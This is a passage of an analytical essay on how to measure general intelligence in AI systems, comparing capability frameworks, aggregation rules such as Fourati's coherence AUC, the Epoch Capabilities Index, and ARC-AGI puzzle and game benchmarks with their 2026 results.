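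*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by another entrant, zxsimon, describes measuring a model's confidence by making it bet instead of asking how sure it is. Suppose a right answer wins 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and declining to answer scores 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%. A model that answers is therefore acting as if it were more than 75% sure, whatever confidence it would report. zxsimon notes that this inference works only if the model is trying to maximise its expected winnings and is indifferent to risk.

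Turn Bench, which won zxsimon and a partner a prize for executive functions, consists of simple turn-based games. In the Farm Games, a player either gathers resources directly or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them later, and the goal changes partway through. In one game, a Claude Haiku model wrote that its farm was a critical mistake, then wrote that it had to finish what it had started, and missed its last chance to recover. In the Battle Games, the player has to discover which creatures beat which. Qwen3-30B found an ideal match-up on its third turn but spent about ten more turns confirming that the alternatives were worse. When the game then reversed the creatures' strengths, the model did not explore again.

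These are recognisable failures of planning and flexibility, but both examples come from small models. All five of zxsimon's human testers found the games quite trivial, but five testers are too few to show that nearly everyone would. If only 55% of people found the games trivial, all five people in a random sample would still do so about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). A reliable baseline would need far more testers, chosen to represent the population. zxsimon also doubts that performance in the games predicts performance at real work.

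In November 2026, Google DeepMind returned to Kaggle with a different sort of test, Humanity's First Exam, which uses 544 prompts to measure reliability (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, it checks whether leading models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time rather than once. A three-week competition offers $50,000 for finding tasks that the models still fail.

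Repetition makes such questions much harder. If attempts are independent, a model with a 98% chance of answering a question correctly has only an 82% chance of doing so ten times in a row. Kelly co-wrote the March framework, which treats variation between attempts mainly as measurement noise, whereas the new exam sets out to measure it. The exam tests real models, but on only one quality, so it does not give them a profile across the ten faculties.

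### Coverage, speed and tools

Both frameworks have ten headings, but they give very different amounts of space to the same abilities. Burnell and colleagues treat social cognition as a full faculty. In *A Definition of AGI*, understanding other people's beliefs is worth 2 points under reasoning, and other social skills fall under common sense and face recognition. Planning is worth one point there, and metacognition has no heading, though the tests for invented answers partly cover it. Mathematics and literacy account for a fifth of the total in *A Definition of AGI*, while the Google DeepMind list has no separate faculty for either.

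The two also treat bodies differently. *A Definition of AGI* leaves out movement and touch because it is meant to measure a mind rather than the quality of its motors and sensors. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot under generation, but leave touch and smell out of their detailed list for now because nobody knows how much these senses matter for intelligent behaviour.

*A Definition of AGI* counts speed as one of its ten domains and gives a point for each of ten tests, such as reaction time and rapid arithmetic. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind want testers to measure response speed for every faculty but do not count speed as a faculty, because it depends on the hardware and the network as well as on how a system thinks. Moving a model to faster chips could add several points to its score under *A Definition of AGI*, while the ten entries in its Google DeepMind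 profile would stay much the same unless the tasks were timed.

I would expect the largest disagreements over results to come from tools, which the two frameworks see in nearly opposite ways.

 

*A Definition of AGI* calls some uses of tools "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model might process weeks of old conversation because it cannot store memories, or search the web because its recall is unreliable. The paper objects that such workarounds are inefficient, break down over long projects and hide the underlying weakness, though it allows search for questions about current affairs.

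Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its tools, so a model that keeps good notes could do well on their memory tests and still earn little or nothing for memory storage under the other framework. The test with notes is more useful to someone deciding whether to use the system at work, but an engineer looking for the model's weak points would learn more by testing it without them.

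### Which people?

*A Definition of AGI* compares systems with "a well-educated adult", but it bases its scoring on exam grades and benchmark thresholds rather than a sample of such adults. The top Advanced Placement grade often corresponds to about the 80th percentile of those who sit the exam, most of whom have just spent a year studying the subject. The paper acknowledges that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every domain it tests, rather than someone with a college degree. An excellent historian who has forgotten her calculus would score below 100%, so a full score requires more than the definition seems to.

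Burnell and colleagues say that earlier benchmarks, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their own baseline is the same as the parcel test's, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They want a wide sample to capture the range of human ability, and they require schooling because real-world work draws on knowledge people usually develop through education and adult life.

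This baseline is more defensible, but the results would still depend on who is sampled. A sample that represents Japan will differ in age and schooling from one that represents Brazil. Psychologists often recruit university students, who tend to be faster and better at memorising than people in their seventies, so a student sample would make the same system look slower and worse at memorising. Even a good sample provides little information about the very top of the range. Among 1,000 representative adults, only about ten are above the 99th percentile on a given faculty, and there may be no leading expert among them. Burnell and colleagues therefore call for further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions from a system that reaches the 99th percentile on every faculty.

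### How many people would pass?

Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would match the abilities of "at least 50% of the human sample". That is true of each faculty taken separately. But very few people are above the median on all ten, so such a system would not resemble an average person, though the description is easy to read that way.

If the ten abilities were independent, the chance of being above the median on all of them would be the same as the chance of ten heads in a row: (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Human abilities are not independent, though. Suppose instead that scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, as in the invented example of verbal and spatial ability. The answer is then exactly 1 in 11, and the proof needs no calculus:

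1. Write each ability score as G + Sᵢ, where G is a general component that all ten abilities share and Sᵢ is specific to one ability. All eleven components are independent, with a median of zero and the same spread. Half of the variation in each score is then shared, which gives the correlation of 0.5.
2. A person is above the median on ability i when G + Sᵢ is greater than zero, which is the same as Sᵢ being greater than −G.
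3. The person is therefore above the median on all ten when −G is smaller than every one of the ten specific components.
4. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, −G has the same distribution as G. That leaves eleven independent numbers from the same distribution, each equally likely to be the smallest. The chance that −G is the smallest is 1/11, or about 9%.

A higher correlation raises the pass rate, but even at 0.8, which would be very high for ten supposedly distinct abilities, only about 23% of people would pass. The rate reaches 50% only if the correlation is 1, which would mean there is effectively only one ability to test.

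By the same symmetry, 1 person in 11 would be below the median on all ten. A system exactly at the median on every faculty would therefore be better than about 9% of people on all ten and worse than another 9% on all ten. The other 82% would be better than the system on some faculties and worse on others. The typical person is above the median on about five of the ten.

Reaching the median on every faculty is thus much harder than matching "an average person". If the faculties correlate at 0.5, the threshold would have to be only about the 14th percentile for half of all people to reach it on all ten. Roughly 1 person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten, which Burnell and colleagues describe as matching almost anyone in the sample.

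Measurement error makes this standard even harder to meet. Suppose a system really is above the median on all ten faculties, and each test has a 90% chance of showing that it is above the median on that faculty. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten tests do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

### Arbitrary borders

A list of human abilities may set arbitrary limits on what counts as intelligence. A deaf scholar would lose most of the 10 points for auditory processing in *A Definition of AGI*, along with those for auditory working memory, but this wouldn't mean she lacked general intelligence. The score can also be wrong for a machine whose abilities are organised in a less familiar way. Burnell and colleagues partly allow for this by noting that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

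The distinction between an ability and a workaround is just as hard to defend. If one of a system's four programs only keeps records for the other three, an assessor could say that the system remembers, or that three programs without memory are consulting a database. People also rely on specialised parts of the brain to form new memories, and nobody calls that a workaround. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in a mode that can write out long reasoning before it answers, which could equally count as using strong writing to make up for weak logic. They also object that workarounds are inefficient and fail on long projects, which is a better argument than the idea that some abilities are genuine and others are not. But that objection would no longer apply if engineers made the workarounds efficient and reliable.

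*A Definition of AGI* replies that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so a test has to start from them. This is a good reason to use human abilities as a checklist. Without one, developers could choose to test whatever their systems already do well, which would be at least as arbitrary. Burnell and colleagues claim less for their list. They call it a starting point, say that some human abilities may not matter for machines, and point out that AI systems already have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers.

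The reply works better for passes than for failures. If a system matched people on every ability in both lists, it would be hard to argue that it was narrow. A low result on one ability is weaker evidence, because the system may be able to do the same work another way. Burnell and colleagues go too far when they write that lagging behind people on even one faculty would "clearly demonstrate" that a system cannot match human generality, especially since they also say that researchers have yet to establish what such a weakness means in practice. An assessor can test what it means in particular cases. If a system cannot hear, the assessor can give it a transcript of a meeting and see whether it follows the argument. If it stores no memories, the assessor can give it a notebook and see how it handles two weeks of work.

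## Combining many abilities into one score

A profile of ten results shows where a system is weak, but a contract or a headline usually needs one number. The rule for combining the results can matter more than the results themselves. GPT-5 is a good test case because *A Definition of AGI* gives its score in every domain. Domain scores here run from 0 to 100.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
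| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | **27** | **57** |

The arithmetic mean is a compensatory rule, under which strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A conjunctive rule requires every ability to reach its own minimum. If the pass mark were 50, GPT-5 would pass on its mean but fail under a conjunctive rule, because it scores below 50 in five domains. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 have a lowest domain score of 0, so comparing them by their weakest domain would show no progress.

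The choice of weights matters less. Doubling the weight of memory storage lowers GPT-5's mean from 57 to 52, and leaving out speed raises it to 60.

### A stricter kind of average

A rule can also fall between the mean and the minimum. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, and that the arithmetic mean hides failures. He replaces it with the generalised mean:

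M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the n domain scores, and p sets how much a strength can offset a weakness. For a system with two scores, 100 and 25, the formula gives the ordinary mean, 62.5, at p = 1. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, √(100 × 25) = 50. At p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, 40. As p falls further, the result approaches the lower score, 25.

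Fourati doesn't pick one value of p. He draws the curve of M(p) from p = −1 to p = 1 and takes its average height, which he calls the area under the curve (AUC):

AUC = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

A system with equal scores in every domain has a flat curve, so its AUC equals its mean. Uneven scores pull the AUC below the mean. GPT-5 has a mean of 58 but an AUC of 24, and GPT-4 has a mean of 27 but an AUC of 7.

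His mean for GPT-5 is 58 rather than 57 because he used a version of *A Definition of AGI* that gave the model a total of 50 for working memory, although the parts add up to only 40. GPT-5 got 20 of 20 points for text, 0 of 20 for sound, 10 of 40 for images and 10 of 20 for combining the senses.

### What to put in place of a zero

GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, which makes its geometric mean zero because the scores are multiplied together. At negative values of p, the formula divides by zero. Fourati therefore replaces any score below a tiny floor with the floor itself. He describes the floor as a constant for numerical stability that can also represent the smallest competence a test can detect.

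The floor turns out to drive the result. This is GPT-5's geometric mean with different floors, using the corrected working-memory score:

| Floor, in points out of 100 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|
| 10 | 49 |
| 1 | 39 |
| 0.01 | 24 |
| 0.0001 | 15 |
| 0.000001 | 10 |

Each tenfold cut in the floor lowers the result by about a fifth, and the test data give no reason to prefer one floor over another. The published domain scores are in steps of 10 points, so a zero could represent any ability too weak to earn the first 10.

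The geometric mean also depends on the units of the floor. Fourati defines scores as running from 0 to 100 and gives the floor as one millionth, which would put the mean near 10. He reports 16, which fits a floor of one millionth on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.0001 points out of 100. His appendix applies the floor this way.

The AUC is less sensitive than the geometric mean, but still too sensitive. With his own inputs and a floor of 1 point, GPT-5's AUC rises from 24 to about 36. That is an increase of about 50% from a change too small for the test to detect.

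The floor can also change which of two systems ranks higher. For example, one system might score 100 in nine domains and 0 in memory storage, while another scores 40 in all ten. The even system has an AUC of 40 whatever the floor. The uneven one gets about 38 with a floor of 0.0001 points and about 56 with a floor of 1 point. Fourati's choice of floor ranks the even system as more general, although it is mediocre in every domain.

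He finds support for the AUC in other tests. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, which is closer to the model's AUC of 24 than to its mean of 58. GPT-4 scored 6% on a hard set of reasoning tasks, close to its AUC of 7. I don't think these matches are much evidence for the AUC, because a percentage on a puzzle set depends on how hard its designers made the puzzles, and GPT-5's AUC would be 36 with a different floor.

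The measure works much better when no score is zero or close to zero. Fourati also applied it to 17 published benchmark results, on which Gemini 3 Pro's lowest score was 23.4%, its mean was 72 and its AUC was 67. For a profile like that, the AUC is a useful warning of unevenness, but the profiles in dispute are the ones with a zero.

### When strengths can make up for weaknesses

The best argument for a conjunctive rule is that abilities work together, so a weakness in one can limit the whole system. *A Definition of AGI* compares a mind to an engine held back by its worst part. The paper still adds the domain scores into a total, but it recommends reporting each domain's score alongside it.

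How much one weak ability lowers a system's overall performance depends on the task. Suppose a job requires three independent steps, which a system completes with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The system succeeds 8% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1), so the average of the three, 63%, is much too high. Now suppose the system can do a job in either of two independent ways, one that works 90% of the time and one that works 10% of the time. It fails only when both fail, so it succeeds 91% of the time, and the average of 50% is too low.

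Some tasks require several abilities together. Following a legal case for a month, for example, takes reading, reasoning and memory. Other tasks can be done in more than one way, such as checking a sum, which takes either good mental arithmetic or a calculator. An assessor would need to know which kind of task is more common, and a list of domain scores doesn't show this.

Fourati also appeals to human psychology, where broad abilities correlate and limits on working memory or processing speed can hold back reasoning. The finding about limits supports him, but the correlation alone does not, because two abilities can rise and fall together across people without either needing the other. Psychologists also usually compute overall IQ by adding subtest scores, which is a compensatory rule.

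Scores under conjunctive rules depend on how finely the assessor divides the abilities. In an appendix, Fourati takes geometric means within each domain as well. GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70 to 19, or to 5 if every part counts equally, because the model scored zero on adapting to unstated rules. Its hearing score falls from 60 to about 1. He concludes that even his score of 24 is an upper bound. I think instead that the rule needs a fixed list of abilities before its scores mean anything, because dividing abilities further adds more chances of a zero, including false zeros from the extra tests.

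An assessor could combine the two kinds of rule by requiring a minimum in the few abilities that a stated use depends on and averaging the rest. British driving examiners do something similar when they fail a candidate for one dangerous fault but tolerate several minor ones. For the parcel depot, the assessor would set a minimum for retaining a rule overnight but not for musical judgement. General intelligence has no stated use, so someone has to argue for each minimum separately.

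### Item response theory

Averages of either kind have a further drawback, which is that they treat a point on an easy test like a point on a hard one. They also need every system to have taken the same tests, and AI developers rarely report the same set. Examiners had this problem long before AI researchers did, because students sit different papers in different years. Their solution was item response theory, which estimates the ability of the people and the difficulty of the questions together. In a common version, the probability that a person answers a question correctly is:

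P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the question's slope, which measures how sharply it separates weaker from stronger people. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. With a slope of 1, a person one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly, a person two units above has 88%, and a person one unit below has 27%.

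We can see how this joins two tests by treating each test as a single question with a slope of 1 and using the average score as the probability. Suppose Ana scores 73% on an easy test and Ben scores 73% on a hard one. Neither takes the other's test, so their scores can't be compared directly. Carol takes both and scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one.

1. Carol's 88% puts her two units above the easy test.
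2. Her 50% puts her exactly level with the hard test, so the hard test is two units harder than the easy one.
3. Ana is one unit above the easy test.
4. Ben is one unit above the hard test, which is three units above the easy test, so he is two units ahead of Ana.

The model also predicts that Ben would score about 95% on the easy test and Ana about 27% on the hard one, and both predictions can be checked. But the whole comparison depends on Carol and on the assumption that both tests measure the same thing.

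### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index is based on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which received funding from Google DeepMind. The paper fitted the same S-shaped curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models tested on several benchmarks play Carol's part, so the paper left out any model with three or fewer results. A computer adjusts every capability, difficulty and slope until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The live index now uses 41 benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Overview*) and adds a Bayesian treatment of uncertainty (Epoch AI, *Methodology*).

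The index uses each benchmark's average score, whereas standard item response theory uses models' answers to individual questions, which many developers don't publish. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its influence, even if no model's answers changed.

Only differences are meaningful on such a scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same, because the formula uses only the gap between them. Doubling all the gaps and halving the slopes changes nothing either. The zero point and unit size are therefore conventions, and Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. There is no maximum, and a model's score can shift slightly when new data are added, even if its own results haven't changed.

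Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored highest on the index, with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. That puts Astra 16 points above GPT-5, which is itself 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon (the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a stated success rate). If that relationship still holds, 16 points would be about three doublings.

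But a score of 166 doesn't show how close Astra is to human level, because no point on the scale marks human level. An assessor can't simply add people to the data, because the formula gives each test-taker only one capability number, and a higher number means a higher expected score on every benchmark. Suppose a person scores 95% on visual puzzles and 25% on a chemistry exam, while a model scores 50% and 85%. No pair of capability numbers can reproduce both results, however difficult each test is.

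The same thing happens between models, on a smaller scale. When Lee breaks the index down by subject, Astra leads in mathematics with a record 170 but trails Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Ho and colleagues also found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. The single number still accounts, on average, for 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

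The index is less informative about abilities that its benchmarks leave out. Ho and colleagues say their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning and is far from covering all economically useful tasks. An early hint of what this can mean in practice comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two that top the index.

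### A general factor in people and in models

A single scale works as well as it does because AI systems that score high on one test tend to score high on others. Psychologists find the same pattern in people and summarise it with the general factor, or g, at the top of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy.

A single score accounts for more of the variation in a set of tests when the tests are correlated. Suppose ten tests each have a variance of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Their total variance is 10. The best single summary is the sum of the ten scores divided by √10, so that the squared weights add up to 1, as they do for a single test. The variance of the sum is 10 × 1 for the tests themselves plus 90 × 0.5 for the ordered pairs, or 55, and dividing by 10 gives 5.5. The single score therefore accounts for 55% of the total variance. If the tests were unrelated, it would account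 for 10%.

Models show a similar pattern. Ho and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Greg Burnham of essentially the same data, in which two such summaries accounted for most of the variation in benchmark scores. One was close to the general capability that the index measures. Burnham called the other "Claudiness", because it combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, as Claude models often do. *A Definition of AGI* also cites two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that various abilities correlate strongly with the amount of computation used to train a model.

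That last finding is also the basis of the main objection. In a primary school, children with bigger feet have larger vocabularies because older children have more of both, and the correlation mostly disappears among children of the same age. Differences in training computation could likewise make models' scores correlate. Suppose a model's scores in arithmetic and translation each equal its size plus an unrelated quirk, and that the variance of size is four times that of either quirk. The two scores then have a correlation of 4/5, or 0.8, across all models, but none among models of the same size.

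There is good evidence that training scale accounts for much of the rise in capability. Ho and colleagues studied three families of Llama models, each trained with the same methods and data throughout, and found that capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation. On their average estimate, ten times the computation adds about 0.39 units on their original capability scale, where the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05. The sample is small, and the estimates vary a good deal.

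Shared training data could have the same effect. Developers train on much of the same public text and often aim for the same benchmarks, and many models are closely related. As a result, 179 models provide much less independent evidence than 179 people would.

Psychologists control for age by comparing people of the same age. Researchers could similarly compare models trained on similar data with similar amounts of computation, and check whether those that are better at arithmetic are still better at translation. If they are, the general factor is more than a proxy for scale. Claudiness suggests that some abilities vary separately once general capability is controlled for, though this is only one pattern in one dataset.

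The cause of the factor may not matter for forecasting benchmark scores, as long as developers keep building models in much the same way. But it is very important if someone reads a high score as evidence of general intelligence, because a factor comes from differences between models and cannot reveal an ability they all lack. If every model scored zero for memory storage, as GPT-5 did, the correlations between the other nine abilities could still be almost perfect, even though none of the models would remember a conversation from the day before.

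## Testing how efficiently a system learns new tasks

A model can have a high average score because of skills it picked up in training and still be unable to learn anything new. Some researchers therefore define intelligence as the ability to acquire skills. They would measure how quickly a system learns tasks it has never seen, rather than how skilled it already is.

### Universal intelligence

The most general definition of this kind comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They measure how well an agent achieves goals across every environment that a computer could simulate:

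Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, which is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. After each action, it returns an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
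- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

The agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in, so it has to learn from the results of its actions. A program that can only play chess would do well in very few environments.

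The weights fall quickly as programs get longer. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of 1/1,048,576, so an agent gains slightly more from mastering one 10-bit environment than from mastering a thousand 20-bit ones. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. In practice, running a hospital ward well would add almost nothing to an agent's score, because a program that simulated the ward would be very long.

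Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. The sum has infinitely many terms, and each weight depends on the length of the shortest program for an environment, which no general method can find. An assessor would have to check every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and Turing proved that no method can always identify which ones. The assessor may find shorter programs but can't be sure that the latest is the shortest. Υ also depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. If one language needs 20 more bits than another to describe a certain maze, the maze's weight differs by a factor of about a million.

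*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes a way to estimate universal intelligence by sampling. The method generates random programs in a very simple language, with shorter programs more likely, and averages an agent's rewards over a limited number of steps. A computer can calculate this estimate, but the result still depends on the choice of language.

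José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a different practical version, the anytime intelligence test, in *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010). It replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts a program's running time, which makes the complexity computable. It uses only environments in which random behaviour earns nothing on average. The test starts with simple environments and short time limits, moves to harder ones when the agent does well, and returns to easier ones when it does badly. An assessor can stop at any time and get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The same procedure should therefore work for both a slow animal and a fast computer.

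In *Comparing Humans and AI Agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried a simplified version on people and on Q-learning, a basic trial-and-error learning algorithm, and the two got similar scores. People learn far better than Q-learning does, so abstract environments drawn largely for their simplicity seem to miss much of what makes human learning powerful.

### Skill bought with training data

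In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argued that any measure of intelligence applies to only a limited range of tasks, and that people building general AI should compare their systems with human intelligence on tasks that people can do.

He mainly objects to using skill as evidence of intelligence. With unlimited training data or built-in knowledge from programmers, a system can become highly skilled at any number of tasks yet have little or no ability to generalise. It can get full marks by storing the answers, or by practising so many variants of a task that the test contains nothing new.

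Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, each task contributes:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Skill is the level of performance the system reaches. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations go beyond what the training situations prepare a system for. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. The full measure averages these contributions over all the tasks in its scope, weighted by how much each task matters.

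Suppose two systems both reach a skill level of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.6, so a test of skill alone would rank them equal. Both start with priors of 0.1, but the first needs 0.2 units of experience and the second needs 0.8. Dividing skill times difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives the first system an efficiency score of 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 and the second a score of 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67.

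Chollet also defines difficulty, priors and experience in terms of the shortest possible programs, so nobody can compute his measure exactly either. His tests are a practical substitute for the formula, designed to hold priors roughly constant and present new tasks.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about the definition, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all of intelligence. An experienced doctor who works out a difficult diagnosis may be using her intelligence without acquiring a skill. The definition is still useful to an assessor because a system that learns quickly should cope better when its work changes.

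### The grid puzzles

Chollet's paper introduced the test now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the test-taker must apply the rule to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2024 competition, which limited computing power, scored 55.5%. OpenAI's o3 model then reached 87.5% outside the competition. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format and harder combinations of rules. The winning competition entry scored 24.03% on it that year and 91.25% in 2026. *Results*, a table from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026.

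Specialised training can produce a high score on ARC without general knowledge. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data in a little over four hours on one graphics processor. The model has no general knowledge and cannot hold a conversation. Cognizant reports that it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles of the same kind.

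*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that a system can solve the puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations, and argues that o3 did something like this with a lot of computing power. A system can check its guesses against the example grids without consequence, whereas a surgeon cannot try a thousand procedures on a patient and keep the best one. The next version of the test partly addresses this objection by counting every action.

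### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaced the puzzles with games. At each turn, a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and chooses from a set of allowed actions. Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win. There are 135 games, each with several levels, and ARC Prize publishes only 25 for practice. It designed all the games to require only basic knowledge, such as the idea that a group of squares can be an object.

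The player has to explore, build a model of how the game works, work out the goal, and plan a way to reach it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report published before the launch, calls the intended result "easy for humans, hard for AI".

To measure human performance, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, says participants received $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they attempted about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. Every environment was solved by at least some participants, though not necessarily by all of them.

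The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the scoring. For each level a system completes, the score is:

(human baseline actions / system's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. ARC Prize planned to stop systems at five times the human number of actions, where the score would be 4%. Later levels count for more because they require a better understanding of the game. The score for each level is capped at 100%, even for a system that takes only 5 actions, so a quick win on one level cannot make up for a slow one elsewhere. Only actions in the game are counted, so thinking does not lower the score.

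ARC Prize has described the baseline in two ways. At the launch, it was the second-best of ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize described it as the median number of actions among players who completed the level. This difference can more than double a low score. If the second-best player needs 20 actions and the median player needs 30, a system that takes 60 gets 11% against the first baseline and 25% against the second.

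Even with a median baseline, the average person scores well below 100%. Half of the people who complete a level take at least the median number of actions, and someone who takes 1.5 times the median scores only 44%. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

### One game, step by step

In The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, a report on ARC Prize's study of failed attempts, the game with the code name cd82 is a good example. A player who solved it might proceed like this:

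1. The first screen shows some coloured shapes, with a small image in the top left corner. The player doesn't know which of them matter.
2. The player tries the available actions and finds that ACTION3 rotates a container.
3. Another experiment shows that ACTION5 pours paint.
4. Rotating the container and pouring again puts the paint on a different side, so the player learns that the angle decides where the paint goes.
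5. The player notices that the small image could be a target, and guesses that the goal is to reproduce it.
6. The player plans which way to turn the container before each pour, carries out the plan, and checks the result against the target.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 learned what ACTION3 did by its fourth step and what ACTION5 did by its sixth, but it never combined the two facts into a plan to line up the container before pouring. It explored well enough but failed to build a working model of the game, a distinction that a pass/fail score would not show.

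Models also mistook new games for familiar ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook one game for Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, when the task involved combinations of keys. The model's prior knowledge made it worse at learning this game because it kept choosing actions based on the wrong rules.

### The rise in scores

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. Its Provider Adapter lets a model use general memory features that its developer built. The main results are:

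| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from an April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*. The first version listed the model at 0.25%, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.37%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the 30.16% figure. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the three latest standard scores, taken from results ARC Prize announced on 4 December.

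A model can do well on the grid puzzles and still do poorly on the games. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize. The leading models have plainly gained an ability that some others still lack, though the table alone isn't enough to tell where it came from.

Practice may explain part of Opus 5's improvement on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the test's format had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. ARC Prize attributes the improvement to stronger logical reasoning. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it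 did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

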